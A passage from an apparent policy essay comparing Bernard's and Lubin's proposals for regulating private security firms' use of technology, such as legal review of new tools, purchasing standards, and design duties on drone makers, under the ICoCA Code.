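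Bernard's *Revisiting the International Regulation of Private Military and Security Companies* also proposes that governments and firms consider revising the Code. Bernard wrote ICoCA's report as its senior policy adviser, so the two are not independent opinions. His most practical point is that security firms mostly buy their technology instead of making it. He would require them to check that a new tool is legal before they use it, as the laws of war require states to do with new weapons. He would also have governments set standards for what firms may buy. He gives the example of Haiti, whose government hired American contractors to work with a task force that used armed drones against gangs. By some accounts the drones killed up to 300 people between March and July 2025.

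Bernard's checks could start with the firms that already belong to ICoCA. Lubin's design duties would fall mostly on the companies that make the technology. His main example is Anduril, an American maker of autonomous drones and surveillance towers. The Code's definition may be wide enough to include such companies, but the Code binds only those that join.
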